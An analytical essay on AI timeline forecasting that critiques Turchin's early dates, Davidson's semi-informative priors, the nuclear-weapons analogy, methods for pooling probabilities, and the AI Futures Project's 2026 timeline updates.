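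Turchin bases a related calculation on Yudkowsky's suggestion that AI depends on one crucial idea. If finding it would take 100 years of research at the old rate, it would take about 14 years with research growing tenfold per decade. Counting from 2012, Turchin gets 2022 to 2027. The arithmetic is correct, but he takes the 100 years from polls in which people expected AI by the end of the century. Those people presumably knew that the field was growing, so he counts the growth twice. He also admits that adding researchers brings diminishing returns, because nobody can read all the papers or test all the ideas.

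### Davidson's priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) gives a much more careful forecast of this type. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

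The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats every possible value of the yearly chance of success as equally likely. After $n$ years of failure, the chance of success within the next $m$ years is $m/(n + m + 1)$. With 64 years of failure up to 2020, the rule gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Gott's formula, which has almost the same form, also gives 20 per cent.

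Davidson rejects this result because Laplace's rule implies that AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the very first year of research. He replaces that with a first-year chance of 1 in $X$. In the simplest version of his model, the rule becomes

$$F(m) = \frac{m}{X + n + m - 1}.$$

When $X = 2$, this is Laplace's rule. Davidson chose an $X$ between 100 and 1,000 based on how often ambitious technologies have succeeded. His central value of 300 lowers the chance by 2036 from 20 per cent to 4 per cent. The same objection applies to Gott's formula, so most of its early probability comes from assuming that AI might have been very easy to build.

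However, research effort has grown much faster than the number of years spent on it. If each fixed percentage increase in total research work counts as another attempt, the central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rises to 8 per cent, and if the attempts are increases in training compute, it rises to 15 per cent. Davidson gives equal weight to these two versions and the one that counts calendar years, assigns a 10 per cent probability to AGI being impossible to build, and gets an overall probability of 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100.

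He calls many of his inputs highly subjective, and the date when the probability reaches 5 per cent depends heavily on them. If his 8 per cent is spread evenly over the 16 years to 2036, that date is about 2030. His high estimate of 18 per cent would move it to 2025, and his low estimate doesn't reach 5 per cent until 2100. This 75-year range is too wide to confirm anyone's estimate of an early date.

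Davidson's result still helps answer people who think that decades of failure make AGI unlikely soon. He argues that someone can put the chance much below 5 per cent by 2036 only if they would have believed, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. But his 8 per cent estimate is for an isolated forecaster who knows nothing about language models. It is a starting point to be adjusted in light of other evidence, so it makes little sense to average it with forecasts that already include that evidence.

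### The nuclear arms race

The "historical analogies" row in Turchin's table rests on a single analogy, the development of nuclear weapons. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt in 1939. The Manhattan Project started in earnest in January 1942 and produced a bomb three and a half years later. Turchin compares 2012, when the deep-learning revolution began, to 1938, and 2017, when Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, to 1939. A new weapon took four to six years once an arms race was under way, so he expects military-grade AI in the early 2020s.

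He writes that the first bomb could not have caused a global catastrophe and that global nuclear war became a real possibility after 10 to 20 years. He also counts 23 years from Einstein's letter to the Cuban missile crisis. The analogy should therefore put dangerous AI between 2027 and 2037, or in 2040 if the missile crisis is the right comparison. The date in his table, 2022, is for a weapon that would not yet count as dangerous in his sense.

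The two matches also conflict, because fission was discovered one year before the letter, but deep learning took off five years before 2017. If 2012 corresponds to 1938, the AI equivalent of the first bomb should have arrived in 2019.

A single success is weak evidence of how long such projects usually take. Governments have funded research on fusion power since the 1950s and still have no commercial power station. In 1939 physicists also knew the reaction that a bomb would use, whereas AI researchers in 2017 had no comparable account of what would make a machine generally intelligent. The analogy does show that a rich state in a hurry can turn a laboratory result into a weapon within a few years. That is a reason to keep some probability on early dates, but it gives no basis for estimating how much.

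### Turning several probabilities into one

Suppose that three forecasts put the chance of dangerous AI by some year at 2, 10 and 30 per cent. The plain average is 14 per cent. Another common rule converts each probability $p_i$ to odds and takes the geometric mean:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}.$$

The odds are 0.020, 0.111 and 0.429. Their geometric mean is 0.099, which is a probability of 9 per cent.

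A single confident forecaster can distort the result of either rule. If the lowest forecast drops from 2 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the plain average barely changes, but the geometric mean falls to 1.7 per cent, and a forecast of zero would reduce it to zero. The plain average is more sensitive to high forecasts. If the highest forecast rises from 30 to 90 per cent, the plain average goes from 14 to 34 per cent, while the geometric mean rises only to 21 per cent.

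The plain average makes sense if the forecasts come from rival models and the planner doesn't know which one is right. If a model has a one in three chance of being right and gives a 30 per cent chance, it adds 10 percentage points to the average, however sceptical the other models are. The geometric mean is better for combining forecasts from people who have judged much the same evidence differently. For estimating the earliest date of a catastrophe, the plain average is probably safer, because it doesn't let one very confident sceptic overrule everyone else.

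A planner should average forecasters' probabilities rather than their dates. Suppose two forecasters each assume a constant yearly risk, and one reaches a cumulative probability of 5 per cent in two years and the other in 40. The average of the two dates is 21 years away. But the average of their probabilities reaches 5 per cent in just under four years, when the first forecaster's probability is nearly 10 per cent and the second's is close to zero.

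Neither kind of average is right for separate pieces of evidence, which should add to one another. Suppose a planner starts from Davidson's 8 per cent and then considers three lines of evidence that each favour arrival by 2036 by 2 to 1. If the three are independent, the planner should double the odds three times, which gives 41 per cent. If all three reflect the same growth in compute, the planner should double the odds only once, which gives 15 per cent. Dependence between the lines therefore matters more here than the choice of average.

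### How far apart are the early date and the median?

Some lines of evidence give a median and others an early date, so a planner who wants to combine them has to convert one into the other. This depends on how the yearly risk changes. Let $r(t)$ be the rate at which dangerous AI arrives, given that it hasn't arrived yet. Then

$$F(t) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^t r(s)\,ds\right).$$

$F$ reaches 10 per cent when the accumulated risk in the integral is 0.105, and 50 per cent when it is 0.693, which is 6.6 times as much. If the risk has been doubling every year from a very low level, the accumulated risk also doubles every year, and the median comes $\log_2 6.6 \approx 2.7$ years after the 10 per cent date. If the risk doubles every four months, the gap is 11 months. If the risk is constant, the wait until the median is 6.6 times the wait until the 10 per cent date, so if the 10 per cent date is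 10 years away, the median is 66 years away.

The surveys look much more like constant risk. In 2023 AI Impacts' respondents put the 10 per cent date 4 years away and the median 24 years away, a ratio of 6. The ratio may be this high partly because the survey averages the forecasts of people who disagree.

In the revision, Turchin argues that the probability of AGI most likely rises exponentially. If it doubles every year, a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2029 means a 50 per cent chance by late 2032, so preparing for the earliest date differs little from preparing for the median. His complaint that people plan for the wrong date is valid only if the risk grows slowly, as in the surveys. If he expects fast growth, he should have argued that the median itself is close.

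### Combined forecasts from 2021 to 2023

In 2021, Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, combined several lines of evidence about transformative AI:

| Evidence | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Davidson's priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

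For 2036 the pooling rule hardly matters, because the plain average of the three estimates is about 13 per cent and the geometric mean of odds gives about 12. For 2060 the plain average would be under 40 per cent, well below Karnofsky's figure. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky uses the priors to work out how strong the other evidence has to be, rather than averaging them with it, and this seems the right way to use a prior. To raise Davidson's 13 per cent to 50, the other evidence has to favour arrival by 2060 by nearly 7 to 1, which is demanding but not outlandish.

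Karnofsky's sources were far from independent. Apart from the survey, the main reports came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run. In his acknowledgements, Davidson thanks Cotra (who produced the anchors), Carlsmith (the brain estimate), Roodman (the growth model), Karnofsky (this summary) and Grace (the survey). Comments from colleagues probably improved each report, but they also make it less surprising that the reports fit together.

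Epoch AI's 2023 review of published timelines found less agreement. Models that used details about AI, such as Cotra's (median 2052), gave earlier dates than models that did not, such as Davidson's (median after 2100). The gap between these medians is a better guide to the uncertainty at the time than any single average.

### The AI Futures forecasts of 2026

The most detailed current combination of these lines of evidence comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

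Both had shortened their estimates of how long METR's horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 per cent horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

The group disliked depending on a required horizon that nobody knows. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more ways to find the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If $u$ is today's uplift, $u^*$ the uplift at the milestone and $T$ the doubling time of $u - 1$, the wait is

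$$T \log_2 \frac{u^* - 1}{u - 1}.$$

Kokotajlo estimates a present uplift of 2, a milestone of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which give a wait of 21 months, until about May 2028. But he thinks the present uplift could be as low as 1.04, which would make the wait 44 months and move the date to spring 2030. The milestone affects the date much less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value from the group's full model, adds under four months.

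All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because they had done so "independently", by which he means that he guessed the inputs without first working out the results. AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own inputs. The three methods also feed into one model, with the same assumptions about future chips and algorithms, so if chip production falls short, all three dates will be too early.

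*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) adds a fourth check. It compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to 75. At 75 per cent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This check at least uses a forecast made in advance, but the same group wrote the scenario and chose the measures for grading it.

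The forecasters take a weighted average of the three methods' results and then adjust it using their own judgement. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 too confident and cut it to 60. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown that would prevent the milestone before 2030, Halstead's 60 per cent falls to 42.

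In November METR reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Within days, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This is close to Turchin's third type of danger, AI that improves itself. In August even Kokotajlo, the boldest of the group, had given the milestone only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

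One report therefore led the group to move its forecast by a year or more, three months after its members had become more confident because three methods agreed. The change may well be right, but its size suggests that the August agreement was weak evidence, since none of the three methods had reflected whatever METR found inside Anthropic.

Other forecasters also revised their dates after the same METR report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes updates by the AI Futures Project, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Paul Christiano, and thinks many of them should have revised their dates months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying. He gives a somewhat less than 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Treating these forecasts as separate confirmations would therefore count the METR report several times.

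### The objection that nobody can predict the timing

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay, which Turchin cites, that predicting when AGI will arrive is almost impossible and that there may be no good signs until two years before it does. He and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are confident about the danger but decline to say when it will come. The book's website illustrates this position with Szilard and the atomic bomb, while Turchin uses the same history to argue for an early date. The history better supports the website's position, because people learned how long the bomb would take only by building it.

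The poor record of dated forecasts also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the timing of AI is unpredictable. But even if the past contains no evidence of when AI will arrive, a forecaster can still assume a constant yearly risk, which determines the probability of arrival by any date. At 1 per cent a year, the 5 per cent date is about five years away and the median about 69. The disagreement is about the size of the yearly risk, and the unpredictability of timing doesn't settle it.

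People who refuse to give a distribution still reveal something about it when they recommend a plan. By the newsvendor formula from the first section, preparing now makes sense only if the probability of arrival is above $c/(c+L)$. Someone who wants an immediate halt to AI development must think either that the chance of early arrival is too large to accept or that little would be lost by waiting. Stating the probability lets others check which of these they believe. Karnofsky adds that a fully developed field of experts might take decades to form, and that publishing an estimate is a good way to find its errors.

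Turchin gives a weaker reply. He says he is predicting the start of a dangerous period, not the arrival of the first AI, but the start of a period is no easier to date. He also expects "black swans", large surprises such as a war or a sudden technical obstacle, about once a decade, and concludes that trends should hold for a few years but not for 10 to 20. If such surprises are random, there is a 74 per cent chance of none in three years and a 37 per cent chance of none in ten. His paper extrapolated several trends for four to seven years, over which a surprise was about as likely as not.

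Because the probabilities are so uncertain, he suggests replacing them with colours, and rates the risk of dangerous AI within a decade as "yellow", meaning that it deserves attention. A colour avoids false precision, but a planner can't use it to choose between a two-year programme and a ten-year one. Mowshowitz's advice is more practical. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 date allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.
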